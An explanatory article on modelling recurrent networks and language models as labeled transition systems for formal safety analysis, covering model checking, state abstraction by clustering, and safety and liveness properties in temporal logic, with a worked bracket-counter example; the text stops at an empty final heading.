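# Modelling neural network behaviour as labeled transition systems for formal safety analysis

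## What is a labeled transition system, and how does a running network become one?

Formal verification means proving or refuting statements about everything a system can do, including behaviour that no test has triggered. Its standard model is the labeled transition system (LTS), which consists of the states a system can be in and the transitions between them, each labeled with the event that causes it. Engineers model vending machines, traffic lights and concurrent programs this way, then use an algorithm to check whether the system can ever reach a state it should not be in.

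Neural networks that process sequences also move from one state to the next. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token it writes becomes input for the next. Researchers can therefore describe both as labeled transition systems and ask the same questions about them as about a traffic light. However, a network usually has infinitely many states, or far too many to list, so most analyses replace it with a simpler transition system, called an abstraction. A result about the abstraction may not hold for the network.

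### States, labels and transitions

Formally, an LTS is a tuple $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0)$, where $Q$ is the set of states, $\Sigma$ is the set of labels (often called "actions"), and $q_0$ is the initial state. The transition relation $\delta \subseteq Q \times \Sigma \times Q$ contains the triple $(q, a, q')$ if the system can move from state $q$ to state $q'$ when $a$ occurs.

Gunter (2020), in *CS477 Formal Software Dev Methods*, illustrates the definition with a candy machine that has four states: Start, Select, GetMarsBar and GetKitKatBar. Paying takes the machine from Start to Select, choosing a bar takes it to the matching "Get" state, and taking the candy returns it to Start. No transition leads directly from Start to GetMarsBar, which formally expresses the rule that candy requires payment.

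A run begins in the initial state and follows transitions from there, for example Start, Pay, Select, ChooseMarsBar, GetMarsBar, TakeCandy, Start. A state is reachable if some run leads to it. An observer often cares only about certain facts, which can be expressed as propositions. A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about a single state, such as "a bar is ready to take". The trace of a run lists the propositions that hold at each step. Gunter and many others use "trace" for the sequence of labels instead, but the version with propositions is needed for temporal logic.

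An LTS is deterministic if it has at most one initial state and each state has at most one successor for each label. A deterministic LTS can still have many runs, because a state can have transitions with different labels. The candy machine, for example, is deterministic, but the customer can choose either bar.

Definitions also differ in how large the set of states $Q$ may be. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) requires it to be finite, while Gunter also allows countably infinite sets. The difference doesn't matter for a candy machine, but it matters a lot for a network whose states are vectors of real numbers.

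### A recurrent network as a transition system

The simplest recurrent network, as the course notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) define it, computes each hidden state from the one before:

$$h_t = \sigma(V h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input symbol in numerical form, $V$ and $W$ are matrices and $b$ is a vector whose values training has fixed, and $\sigma$ is an activation function, which acts on each number separately. The result depends only on the previous hidden state and the current symbol, so earlier symbols affect it only through the hidden state.

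A recurrent network has all the parts of an LTS. Its hidden states are the states, its input symbols are the labels, and its starting vector is the initial state. Its update function $f$ gives a transition from $h$ to $h'$ with label $x$ exactly when $h' = f(h, x)$. The system is deterministic because $f$ is a function, and it never blocks an input because $f$ accepts every symbol in every state. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) compares the network's definition with that of a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a finite transition system with a set of accepting states. The main difference it notes is that the automaton's state set must be finite.

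McCulloch and Pitts described early recurrent networks, which they called "nerve nets with circles", in 1943, and Kleene recast them as finite automata in 1956. Rodrigues, Costa and Siegelmann (2001), in *Verifying Properties of Neural Networks*, gave an explicit construction of a labeled transition system (LTS) from a network, with all real vectors of the right length as states and the input patterns as actions. They used it to prove temporal properties by hand, including that a two-neuron network can visit one state infinitely often. Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, are the usual reference for the approach in safety analysis. They proposed an LTS model of RNN behaviour and a set of properties specific to RNNs. Their state safety properties apply to individual states, and their temporal safety properties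 apply to sequences of states. They estimated how often networks satisfy both kinds by sampling runs at random.

The construction is exact because any sequence of inputs takes the network and its LTS through the same vectors. Whatever holds for one therefore holds for the other, and the question of faithfulness arises only when someone simplifies the LTS. The full state set is uncountable, but at most countably many states are reachable from the initial state, because a finite alphabet yields only countably many finite input strings and each string leads to one vector.

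### A bracket counter, worked by hand

A network with a single unit is enough to show all of this. Its hidden state is one number $h$, which starts at 0, and its update is

$$h' = \max(0,\ h + x)$$

with $x = +1$ for the symbol "(" and $x = -1$ for the symbol ")". In terms of the general equation, $V$ and $W$ are both 1, $b$ is 0, and $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network counts open brackets. Its first four states have these successors:

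| State | Next state after "(" | Next state after ")" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |

The system has infinitely many reachable states, so the table never ends. A string of $n$ opening brackets leads to state $n$, for every whole number $n$ from 0 upwards.

On the input "(()" the run is

$$0 \xrightarrow{\ (\ } 1 \xrightarrow{\ (\ } 2 \xrightarrow{\ )\ } 1$$

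and the network ends in state 1, with one bracket still open. Now take two propositions, "no bracket is open" (true when $h = 0$) and "at least two are open" (true when $h \geq 2$). The trace of this run has four entries: the first proposition alone, neither, the second alone, neither. States 1 and 3 differ, but an observer with only these two propositions cannot tell state 3 from state 2.

Different histories can also end in the same state. The strings "(" and "(()" both lead to 1, and the network behaves identically from then on. The unmatched string ")" leads back to 0, the same state as the empty string, so the counter does not record the surplus closing bracket. A state of $h = 0$ therefore does not guarantee that the string is balanced.

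The activation function makes the system infinite. If every unit can only output 0 or 1 and the weights are integers, a network with $d$ units has at most $2^d$ hidden vectors after its first step, and the course notes show how to turn any such network into a DFA. Rodrigues and colleagues also relied on integer weights to get a finite system that their software could check automatically. The bracket counter has integer weights too, but its ReLU has no upper limit, so integer weights alone don't make its system finite.

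### Faults that need several steps

Much of the work on verifying neural networks proves properties of a single forward pass, relating one input to one output. This leaves a gap for networks that run over many steps, as a small change to the counter shows. Suppose a programmer caps the count at 3, so that $h' = \min(3, \max(0, h + x))$. On every string of up to six symbols, the capped counter and the original agree on whether any bracket is open. They first disagree on "(((()))", which has four opening and three closing brackets. The capped counter reaches 3, stays there for the fourth "(", and then falls to 0 with one bracket still open. Someone would need to know the whole string to see that the final output is wrong, and the step that caused the error came three symbols earlier.

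Real hardware also imposes a cap of this kind on the original counter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 plus 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the count stays there. The infinite system describes the network's equation, but the program that runs has finitely many states, so its behaviour differs from the infinite system's on very long inputs.

Outputs that are each acceptable can still be wrong because of their order. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) studies a small language model that plans how to manufacture a part. By convention, a plan has one shape-giving operation, then any number of refining operations, then any number of finishing ones. Refining and finishing operations are both valid tokens, but a plan that puts a refining operation after a finishing one breaks the convention, and checking each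 token on its own cannot detect this.

Small error rates at each step also add up over a long output. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, considers a model that puts 3% of its probability on implausible tokens at each step. A check of one step would find a plausible token 97% of the time, but the probability of avoiding every implausible token over 500 tokens is $0.97^{500}$, which is less than one in a million. One implausible token can also make the rest of the output worse, because the model conditions on it from then on.

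### Language models that read their own output

For a language model that generates text, the simplest choice of state is the text so far, which consists of the prompt and every token the model has written. The label is the next token, and the transition appends it to the text. Once the model emits its end-of-sequence token, the system enters a final state and stays there. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same construction to analyse the training of language models, with $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ for a prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. As with the recurrent network, the transition itself is deterministic, since a given text and next token produce only one longer text.

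Unlike the bracket counter, this system never returns to an earlier state, because each transition makes the text longer. The states therefore form a tree with the prompt at its root. For example, "(" and "(()" are separate states here, although the bracket counter merges them into one. Using the whole text as the state keeps the description exact, but the tree grows exponentially with the text's length. The state could also be defined differently, for example as the window of most recent tokens that the model can take in.

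The two kinds of network also differ in what selects the label. Tretmans (2018), in lecture slides on testing, divides the labels of a drinks machine into inputs and outputs. The user initiates the inputs (coins), which the machine cannot refuse, and the machine initiates the outputs (coffee and tea), which the user cannot refuse. When a recurrent network reads a string, the symbols are inputs that come from outside, and a safety analysis has to allow for any of them. A language model that generates text selects its own labels, so they are outputs. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule selects one, either by taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities.

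Under greedy decoding, a prompt has exactly one run. Random sampling allows many runs and gives each a probability, which turns the LTS into a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), a transition system whose transitions carry probabilities that sum to 1 at each state. If a user types the brackets in the bracket counter, the run for "(()" is possible but has no probability attached. If a sampler writes "(" with probability 0.6 and ")" with probability 0.4 at every step, the same run has probability $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. We can then ask how probable it is that the count reaches 3 within three steps, instead of whether it can reach 3. That probability is $0.6^3 = 0.216$.

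An analyst who tests only the greedy run therefore learns little about a model that samples. If the leading token has probability 0.45 at every step, a figure Aboulalaâ uses for illustration, a sampler follows the greedy path for ten steps with probability $0.45^{10}$, about once in 2,900 attempts. A conversation with a chatbot involves both kinds of choice, because the user's messages come from outside and the model samples its replies. The analyst must cover every message the user might send and weigh the replies by their probability.

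### Searching for a violation

Model checking is the algorithmic search of a transition system for a violation of a property. For a property of single states, the analyst specifies a set of bad states, and the system is safe if none of them is reachable, as *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) states. The algorithm starts at the initial state, computes the successor for every label, checks whether each new state is in the bad set, and records which state and label led to it. If it finds a bad state, it follows these records back to the start and returns the run as a counterexample that an engineer can replay. If it runs out of new states without finding a bad one, the property holds for every run, however long. For properties about the order of several states, the search also tracks how far each run has progressed towards a violation.

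Gunter's slides give the example of a crossing with a north–south light, an east–west light and a variable for whose turn it is. Each light has three colours and the turn has two values, so there are $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ conceivable states. The bad ones are those in which neither light is red. A search from the two states where both lights are red finds only six reachable states. At least one light is red in each of them, so the crossing never enters a bad state.

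On the bracket counter, whether the search stops depends on the property. For "at most two brackets are ever open", it visits 0, 1, 2 and 3 and returns "(((" as the counterexample. For "the count is never negative", it finds no violation but never stops, because each round reaches a new state, even though the formula $\max(0, h + x)$ shows that the property holds. A better search would not solve this problem in general. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, any nontrivial property of input–output behaviour, though algorithms for restricted classes of networks remain possible.

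## What should count as a state of the network?

What the analyst treats as a state determines whether a search like the one for a negative count ever finishes. If the analyst merges all the bracket counter's values above zero into a single state, "some bracket is open", the system has only two states and the search finishes within a few steps. But one open bracket and five open brackets are then the same state, so the analyst can't use this system to check whether more than two are ever open.

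A state summarises the network's past inputs. Two input histories should lead to the same state only if the differences between them don't matter for anything the analyst wants to know. Researchers have used four kinds of summary, which differ in how readily they assign different histories to the same state.

| State | Two histories share a state if | What it preserves | What it loses or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
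| Exact hidden vector | they leave identical numbers in the network | everything a recurrent network will do next | far too many states to list |
| Full text so far | the texts are identical | everything, including the history itself | histories never merge |
| Cluster of similar vectors | their vectors lie in the same region | approximate behaviour, in few states | exactness, and usually determinism |
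| Class of equivalent prefixes | every continuation gives the same outputs after both | all outputs, in the fewest possible states | internal values; very hard to compute |

### Prefixes that no continuation can tell apart

The last row of the table is the standard notion in automata theory, where it goes by the name of Myhill–Nerode equivalence. Write $\text{out}(u)$ for the network's output after it has read the string $u$. Two prefixes $u$ and $v$ are equivalent if

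$$\text{out}(uw) = \text{out}(vw) \quad \text{for every continuation } w,$$

including the empty one. The classes form a deterministic transition system. If $u$ and $v$ are equivalent, then $ua$ and $va$ are equivalent for any symbol $a$, because a continuation $w$ that separated $ua$ from $va$ would give a continuation $aw$ that separated $u$ from $v$. No deterministic system with the same outputs has fewer states.

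The number of classes depends on the output. If the bracket counter outputs whether any bracket is open, every count is a separate class, because $m$ closing brackets bring a count of $m$ to zero but leave any higher count above zero. If it outputs whether the string has odd length, there are only two classes, and "(" and "(((" are in the same one. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition for language models, where prefixes that reach the same state are interchangeable for one particular computation but may differ for another.

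Counting each distinct hidden vector as a state often separates vectors that lead to the same outputs. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units to report whether the number of ones read so far is odd, a task that needs only two states. They trained it on all sequences of up to ten symbols and treated each distinct hidden vector as a state. Early in training, the states formed a tree, with a separate state for each sequence. When the training error reached zero, vectors began to coincide, until the automaton was finite and the network handled sequences of any length they tried, up to 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged agreed on every future output. Many other pairs also agreed but never merged, so the final automaton had far more than two states. A standard minimisation algorithm reduced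 it to two.

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. If one of two nearby vectors already produces the right output, moving the other towards it reduces the error. In their experiments, mergers happened only with small initial weights and enough training data. Otherwise the network fitted its training data with the full tree and did not generalise.

Equivalence classes are hard to find directly. Testing continuations can show that two prefixes differ, but it cannot show that they are equivalent unless the analyst knows a bound on the number of states. Algorithms that learn an automaton by querying the network therefore test only finitely many continuations.

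Language models add a further difficulty because they output a list of probabilities, and two different prefixes rarely give exactly the same list. Matching lists within a tolerance doesn't give well-defined classes. With a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.54, and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 does not match 0.58.

The exact hidden vector is also less useful for a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, than for a recurrent network. A transformer computes a vector for each token, but the next token's vector depends on all the earlier ones, so the latest vector alone doesn't determine what follows. A complete state has to include the vectors of every earlier token, so it grows with the text.

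### Finite, but far too many

A network that runs on real hardware with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so in principle an exhaustive search would always finish.

In practice, there are too many possible states to check one by one, whether a state is a hidden vector or a text. A recurrent network with 128 hidden numbers of 32 bits each has up to $2^{4096}$ hidden vectors, or about $10^{1233}$. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form $50{,}000^{10}$ texts, or about $10^{47}$. A computer that checked $10^{18}$ of these texts per second would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ years, and each additional token would multiply that time by 50,000.

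These are upper limits, and a network may reach only a tiny fraction of its possible vectors. The bracket counter with a cap of 3 reaches four of the roughly four billion values that a 32-bit number can take. Showing that the reachable set is small requires either completing the search or reasoning from the network's equations. Because the number of states is finite, a network that reads the same symbol repeatedly must eventually repeat a state, but the first repeat could in theory come only after $2^{4096}$ steps.

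### Networks that count

Some tasks need more states as the input gets longer, however the analyst defines a state. Suppose a DFA with $k$ states has to track open brackets. Among the $k+1$ strings with 0 to $k$ opening brackets, two must lead to the same state. The DFA then treats them identically, although they need different numbers of closing brackets. Nesting up to depth $d$ therefore takes at least $d+1$ states, which is why the counter capped at 3 failed on a fourth open bracket.

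Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that a recurrent network can represent the states of a DFA as regions of its vector space, but can also learn languages that no DFA can process. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) studied how reliably trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) count. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries two vectors, a cell state and a hidden state. The cell state can grow without limit and act as a counter. The final classifier receives only the hidden state, whose values always lie between −1 and 1 because they are computed from the tanh of the cell state.

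As the count grows, successive hidden states get closer together until the classifier can't distinguish them. If each bracket added 1 to the cell state, for example, counts of 10 and 11 would both give a tanh of exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Dave and colleagues also found that the LSTM's gates, which control what it keeps and erases, eventually disrupt the count in the cell state itself.

A network can score well on ordinary tests without counting accurately. Dave and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. One task was to recognise strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order. When the incorrect strings were random, the networks averaged 99.3% accuracy over ten training runs. When they were near misses, such as one a too few and one b too many, the average fell to 74.4%. Networks whose recurrent weights stayed at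 their random starting values, with only the classifier trained, scored 74.5%. An analyst would be wrong about long inputs if they modelled such a network as a perfect counter, or if they built a finite automaton from short strings and assumed that it extends to longer ones.

### From hidden vectors to a small automaton

Because the exact descriptions are so large, most practical work uses clusters. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the basic procedure to Giles and colleagues, who worked on it around 1990. It has changed little since:

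1. **Collect hidden vectors.** Run the trained network on many strings and record its hidden vector after every symbol.
2. **Partition them.** The early method cuts the range of each hidden number into bins. With two bins and a threshold of 0.5, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0). The number of regions doubles with every hidden unit, so 128 units already give $2^{128}$. Later work mostly uses k-means, an algorithm that divides the vectors into $k$ groups and assigns each vector to the group with the nearest average.
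3. **Record transitions.** Whenever a symbol $a$ took the network from a vector in cluster $c$ to one in cluster $c'$, add one to the count $N(c, a, c')$.
4. **Estimate frequencies.** Divide by the number of times the network read $a$ in cluster $c$:

$$\hat{P}(c' \mid c, a) = \frac{N(c, a, c')}{N(c, a)}$$

Keeping all the transition frequencies gives a probabilistic model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) instead extract a DFA in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They keep only the most frequent successor for each cluster and symbol, then merge redundant states with a minimisation algorithm.

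The bracket counter shows what can go wrong. Take three clusters, "none open" (count 0), "few open" (1 or 2) and "many open" (3 or more), and collect vectors from the strings "(())", "()()" and "((()". The twelve recorded transitions are:

| Cluster | After "(" | After ")" |
|---|---|---|
| None open | few: 4 of 4 | no observations |
| Few open | few: 2 of 3; many: 1 of 3 | none: 3 of 4; few: 1 of 4 |
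| Many open | no observations | few: 1 of 1 |

The counter is deterministic, but "few open" now has two successors for each symbol. The model therefore allows a run that reads "(" and then any number of closing brackets while staying in "few open", which the counter cannot do. The model also lacks some of the counter's transitions, because no string in the sample triggered them. So it is neither an over-approximation, which would allow every run of the network, nor an under-approximation, which would allow only real runs.

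Keeping only the most frequent successors restores determinism but introduces errors. The resulting DFA moves from "few open" to "none open" on every ")", so after "(()" it is in "none open" even though one bracket is still open. The frequencies also depend on the sample. The 3 in 4 figure comes from these three strings, and a sample with deeper nesting would give a different figure for the same network.

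### Kolen's objection

In this example, giving each count up to 3 its own cluster would remove the ambiguity among small counts. Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, raised an objection that adding clusters does not answer. A recurrent network can be sensitive to initial conditions, meaning that tiny differences between hidden vectors grow with each step. Two vectors in the same cluster may then end up far apart after identical inputs. A deterministic network will look nondeterministic, and the finite-state description will be an artifact of how the observer divided the space.

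For example, suppose a state $h$ between 0 and 1 changes at each step to $2h$ if $h$ is at most one half, and to $2 - 2h$ otherwise. A recurrent network with two ReLU units can compute this function. Each step doubles the distance between any two values on the same side of one half. Suppose an analyst divides the range into 1,024 equal clusters. After ten steps, the values that began in any one cluster cover the whole range, so the analyst cannot use the starting cluster to rule out any current state. Doubling the number of clusters delays this by one step.

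Each step can instead bring nearby vectors closer together, so that small differences die out and a cluster behaves almost like a single state. Whether the objection holds is therefore an empirical question about which kind of dynamics training produces.

### What trained recurrent networks do

Wang and colleagues tried to answer Kolen with experiments on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple languages over 0 and 1 whose DFAs have between three and six states. For each grammar they trained ten networks, each with a different random initial hidden vector, and extracted a DFA from each network with every number of clusters from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per grammar. They counted an extraction as successful if the DFA classified every test string correctly. The success rate was 100% for the easiest grammar, 50% for the hardest and 75% on average. Many failures came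 from using too few clusters, and with enough clusters the initial vector made little difference.

This only partly answers Kolen. Wang and colleagues varied the vector from which each network started training, and each network then adapted to its own starting point. They did not test whether nearby vectors inside one trained network stay close to each other, which is the subject of Kolen's argument.

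Wang and colleagues' measure of success is also a problem for safety analysis, because it compares the DFA with the grammar rather than with the network. On grammar 3, after ten rounds of training, a network classified 99% of short test strings correctly but only 9% of strings with 200 symbols. The DFA extracted from it was correct. They present this as an advantage, since the DFA could replace the network on long inputs. But someone who verified the DFA and then deployed the network would have missed nearly all of the network's errors on long strings.

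Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, tested a wider range of languages. They generated about 500 random regular languages, each recognised by a minimal DFA of up to 14 states, and trained one network on each. They ran each network and its DFA on the same strings and trained a decoder to predict the DFA's state from the network's hidden vector. The decoders were not very accurate, and they got worse as the DFAs got larger. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, so the simplicity of the linear decoders does not explain the low accuracy.

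Accuracy rose when Michalenko and colleagues merged a few DFA states into "superstates". Their merges helped more than random ones, so the gain didn't come only from having fewer states to choose from. Many of the merges also made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the first states to merge both read a run of the letters a to d, at different places in the address. The networks thus seem to blur some of the distinctions that the exact language requires. An automaton with merged states accepts every string that the original accepts, and possibly more, so an automaton built from the networks' hidden vectors may be too permissive.

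The most direct test of clustering comes from Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. They trained networks of four types on 59 regular languages and kept the 1,350 that reached at least 80% accuracy. For each cluster they calculated an ambiguity score:

$$\text{amb} = -\sum_{q} p_q \log_{|Q|} p_q$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of the cluster's vectors that correspond to state $q$ of the correct DFA, and $|Q|$ is the number of states in that DFA. The score is 0 if all vectors in the cluster correspond to the same state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all $|Q|$ states. With four states, a cluster split evenly between two of them scores 0.5.

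With eight times as many clusters as the DFA has states, k-means grouped the vectors without any ambiguity in 58% of the networks. The average ambiguity was only 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. Another algorithm, mean shift, achieved perfect scores in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but used up to 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 vectors. Clusters of one or two vectors are unlikely to be ambiguous because they group so little, which also means they barely simplify the network.

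Gated recurrent units (GRUs), a relative of the LSTM, gave the cleanest clusters. Networks with ReLU units gave the most ambiguous ones, perhaps because nothing limits how large their hidden values can grow. Ambiguity also fell as networks became more accurate during training. The clusters are therefore least reliable for the networks that make the most mistakes, which is a problem for safety analysis. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that most networks form meaningful clusters, but that safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving cannot rely on clustering alone.

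Together, these studies show that Kolen's worst case is not typical of networks trained on regular languages. But a regular language has a finite-state solution by definition, and the researchers knew what it was in these experiments, whereas for most real tasks nobody knows whether one exists.

### Clusters in transformers

LUNA (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply the procedure to a large language model, the small open model Alpaca-7b. Alpaca-7b produces 131,072 hidden numbers per token (32 layers with 4,096 each), so LUNA first compresses them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. It then partitions the compressed vectors with a grid or a clustering algorithm and counts transitions between the parts to build a Markov chain, or a related model with an extra layer of hidden states.

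Song and colleagues used these models to detect abnormal behaviour. To detect untruthful answers, they scored each abstract state by how truthful the answers passing through it had been, then scored each new answer by averaging the scores of its states. One answer included the false claim that water vapour is denser than air, and its path entered a low-scoring state at the word "denser". To detect adversarial inputs (altered to cause errors) and inputs in an unusual style, they used transition probabilities instead.

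Song and colleagues tried 180 settings and measured how well each separated normal from abnormal cases. On their measure, the area under the ROC curve, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Abnormal behaviour | Average over settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial input | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Untruthful answer | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The averages are not far above chance, and the best settings were selected from 180 attempts. The best detector of adversarial inputs used a ten-dimensional grid with more than 100 billion cells, but the dataset had only 11,484 inputs, so nearly all the cells must have been empty. LUNA can be useful as a warning signal, but its Markov chain could not be used to verify the language model's behaviour. Its states also leave out the vectors of earlier tokens, which still influence what a transformer does next.

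Since no one knows the correct states for natural language, LUNA had nothing to compare its states with. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) avoided this problem by using training data generated from known states. The data came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol from each, with four states and six symbols. At the "easy" level, most states had a characteristic symbol. The first state, for example, emitted its characteristic symbol 78% of the time. At the "hard" level that figure was 24%, and the symbols gave little indication of the state. The probabilities of moving between states were the same at every level.

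X trained five small transformers at each of three levels, and all fifteen came close to the best possible predictions. It then grouped their internal vectors into four clusters with k-means, matched the clusters to the planted states, and counted transitions on new sequences. The table gives the mismatch between the recovered and true transition probabilities, measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

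| Level | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

At the easy level, the clusters recovered much of the planted structure, but so did clusters from an untrained transformer. The visible symbols nearly reveal the states, and even an untrained network's internal vectors carry information about its input. X added the comparison with an untrained transformer in an October 2026 revision of the study, which first appeared in May. Without this comparison, the easy result would have looked like evidence that the transformer had learned the four states. Training made a clear difference only at the medium level, and at the hard level recovery was no better than with random states.

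X also tested whether the clusters affected the output, by replacing a transformer's internal vector with one from another sequence. If a cluster works as a state, a replacement from the same cluster should change the output little, and one from a different cluster should change it more. At the easy level, the output shifted by a KL divergence of 0.009 for the same cluster and 0.236 for a different one. The shifts were 0.007 and 0.080 at the medium level, and 0.001 and 0.003 at the hard level.

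In the hard case, the transformers predicted almost optimally without any trace of four separate states. An optimal predictor can't determine which hidden state the process is in, so it keeps a probability for each of the four, and these probabilities can take a continuous range of values. Two prefixes that lead to different probabilities generally require different predictions, so they are not Myhill–Nerode equivalent. A process with four states can therefore require a predictor with infinitely many states. If the symbols reveal the hidden state clearly, the probabilities bunch near a few values and clusters approximate them well, but otherwise the probabilities may not form distinct clusters.

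Even at the easy level, the clusters were not complete states. Knowing the previous cluster as well as the current one slightly improved predictions of the next, so the current cluster did not capture everything relevant about the past. The procedure also had help that an analyst of a real model would lack, because X gave k-means the correct number of states and used the true labels to match clusters to those states. X makes no claim about large language models. To test one in the same way, researchers would need to specify the candidate states independently, before looking at the clusters, and check that the visible text alone does not account for them.

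## What do state and temporal safety properties say about a network?

After choosing the states, the analyst must specify which behaviour counts as wrong. They start from the propositions that make up a trace, each of which is a yes-or-no statement about a single state. *LTL Model Checking* (Lerda and Behl) gives the example "voltage > 5". For a network, a proposition could be "the top next symbol has a probability above 0.9" or "at least one bracket is open".

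Many rules also mention symbols, which label transitions rather than states. Course slides from UNSW Sydney use propositions for this, such as "just took transition labelled x". Such a proposition describes the state only if the state records the last symbol, so the bracket counter needs two states for the count 1, one that follows "(" and one that follows ")". In the formulas below, "opened" is true just after the network reads or writes "(", and "closed" is true just after it reads or writes ")".

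### Violations that show up in finite time

A property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. The main division is between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Katoen (2019), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, credits this division to Leslie Lamport, who drew it in 1977.

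The formal definition of safety uses bad prefixes. $P$ is a safety property if every trace $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite beginning $\hat\sigma$ such that

$$\hat\sigma\,\tau \notin P \quad \text{for every continuation } \tau.$$

This beginning is the bad prefix. Nothing the system does afterwards can repair the violation, so a finite run is enough to prove it.

A state safety property, which Katoen calls an invariant, requires one condition to hold in every reachable state. The analyst can check it by looking at the reachable states one at a time. The rule that a cash machine may pay out only after someone has entered the correct PIN can't be checked this way, because whether a payout breaks the rule depends on what happened earlier in the run.

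Whether a rule is temporal depends on what the states record. If the cash machine's state includes a flag for "PIN accepted", the rule applies to single states and requires the flag to be set whenever the machine pays out. If a language model's state is the full text so far, each state contains its whole history, so every safety property of the text is a state property. If the states are hidden vectors or clusters, different histories can share a state, and the same property may become temporal.

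Liveness properties have no bad prefixes, because any finite run can still continue in a way that satisfies them. In Katoen's example, two programs use a lock to share a resource. The lock ensures that they never use the resource at the same time, which is a safety property. It doesn't ensure the liveness property that a waiting program eventually gets its turn, because the other program may take the resource repeatedly. No finite run can violate this liveness property, because the waiting program could still be next.

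The two kinds of property also need different proofs. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, which trains neural networks as proofs about other systems, combines an inductive invariant with a ranking function. An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every transition preserves, such as "the count is at least 0" for the bracket counter. A ranking function is a quantity that keeps falling until the good event happens. For example, if the counter reads only closing brackets, the count falls by one at each step and must reach 0.

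A system can satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. A language model that ends every text immediately never writes anything forbidden, but it is useless. Most specifications therefore also require some progress. In the 1980s, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider built on Lamport's distinction by showing that every property of single runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, though one of the two may be trivial.

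### Writing properties in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for properties of single runs. It adds these operators to "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (written →):

| Formula | Meaning at a given step |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| G p | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
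| p R q | q holds up to and including the first step where p holds, or forever if p never does |

U and R stand for "until" and "release". The cash machine's rule is "correct PIN R no payout". The similar formula "no payout U correct PIN" also requires that someone eventually enters the correct PIN, so a machine that nobody uses would violate it. The "until" version illustrates Alpern and Schneider's result, because it combines a safety requirement (no payout before the PIN) with a liveness requirement (the PIN comes eventually).

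A state safety property has the form G p. On the bracket counter, G(h ≥ 0) holds and G(h ≤ 2) fails on "(((", as the search in the first section found. A common form for temporal safety properties is G(p → X q), which requires q to hold one step after every step where p holds. Take

$$G(h \geq 2 \rightarrow X\, h \geq 1).$$

This holds on the counter because one symbol changes the count by at most 1. The similar formula G(h ≥ 1 → X h ≥ 1) fails on "()", where the count goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The step from 1 to 0 violates the formula, although neither state is bad by itself.

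Temporal properties can also locate an error sooner than a check of the output. The counter with a cap of 3, for example, gives its first wrong output three symbols after the step that causes it. For each number $n$, the analyst can require

$$G(h = n \rightarrow X(\text{opened} \rightarrow h = n+1)),$$

so that every opening bracket raises the count by exactly one. The capped counter violates the formula for $n = 3$ on "((((", at the step where it loses count. The earlier formula, G(h ≥ 2 → X h ≥ 1), holds on the capped counter too and would not have revealed the fault.

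A formula can be a reasonable requirement for a network that writes text but not for one that reads it. For example, G(h = 0 → X not closed) forbids a closing bracket when no bracket is open. A violation is the model's mistake if a language model writes the brackets, but if the network only reads them, any user can cause a violation by typing ")". In that case, the analyst should make the input condition an assumption in the formula, so that the formula constrains the network only on inputs that meet it.

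### Runs that end

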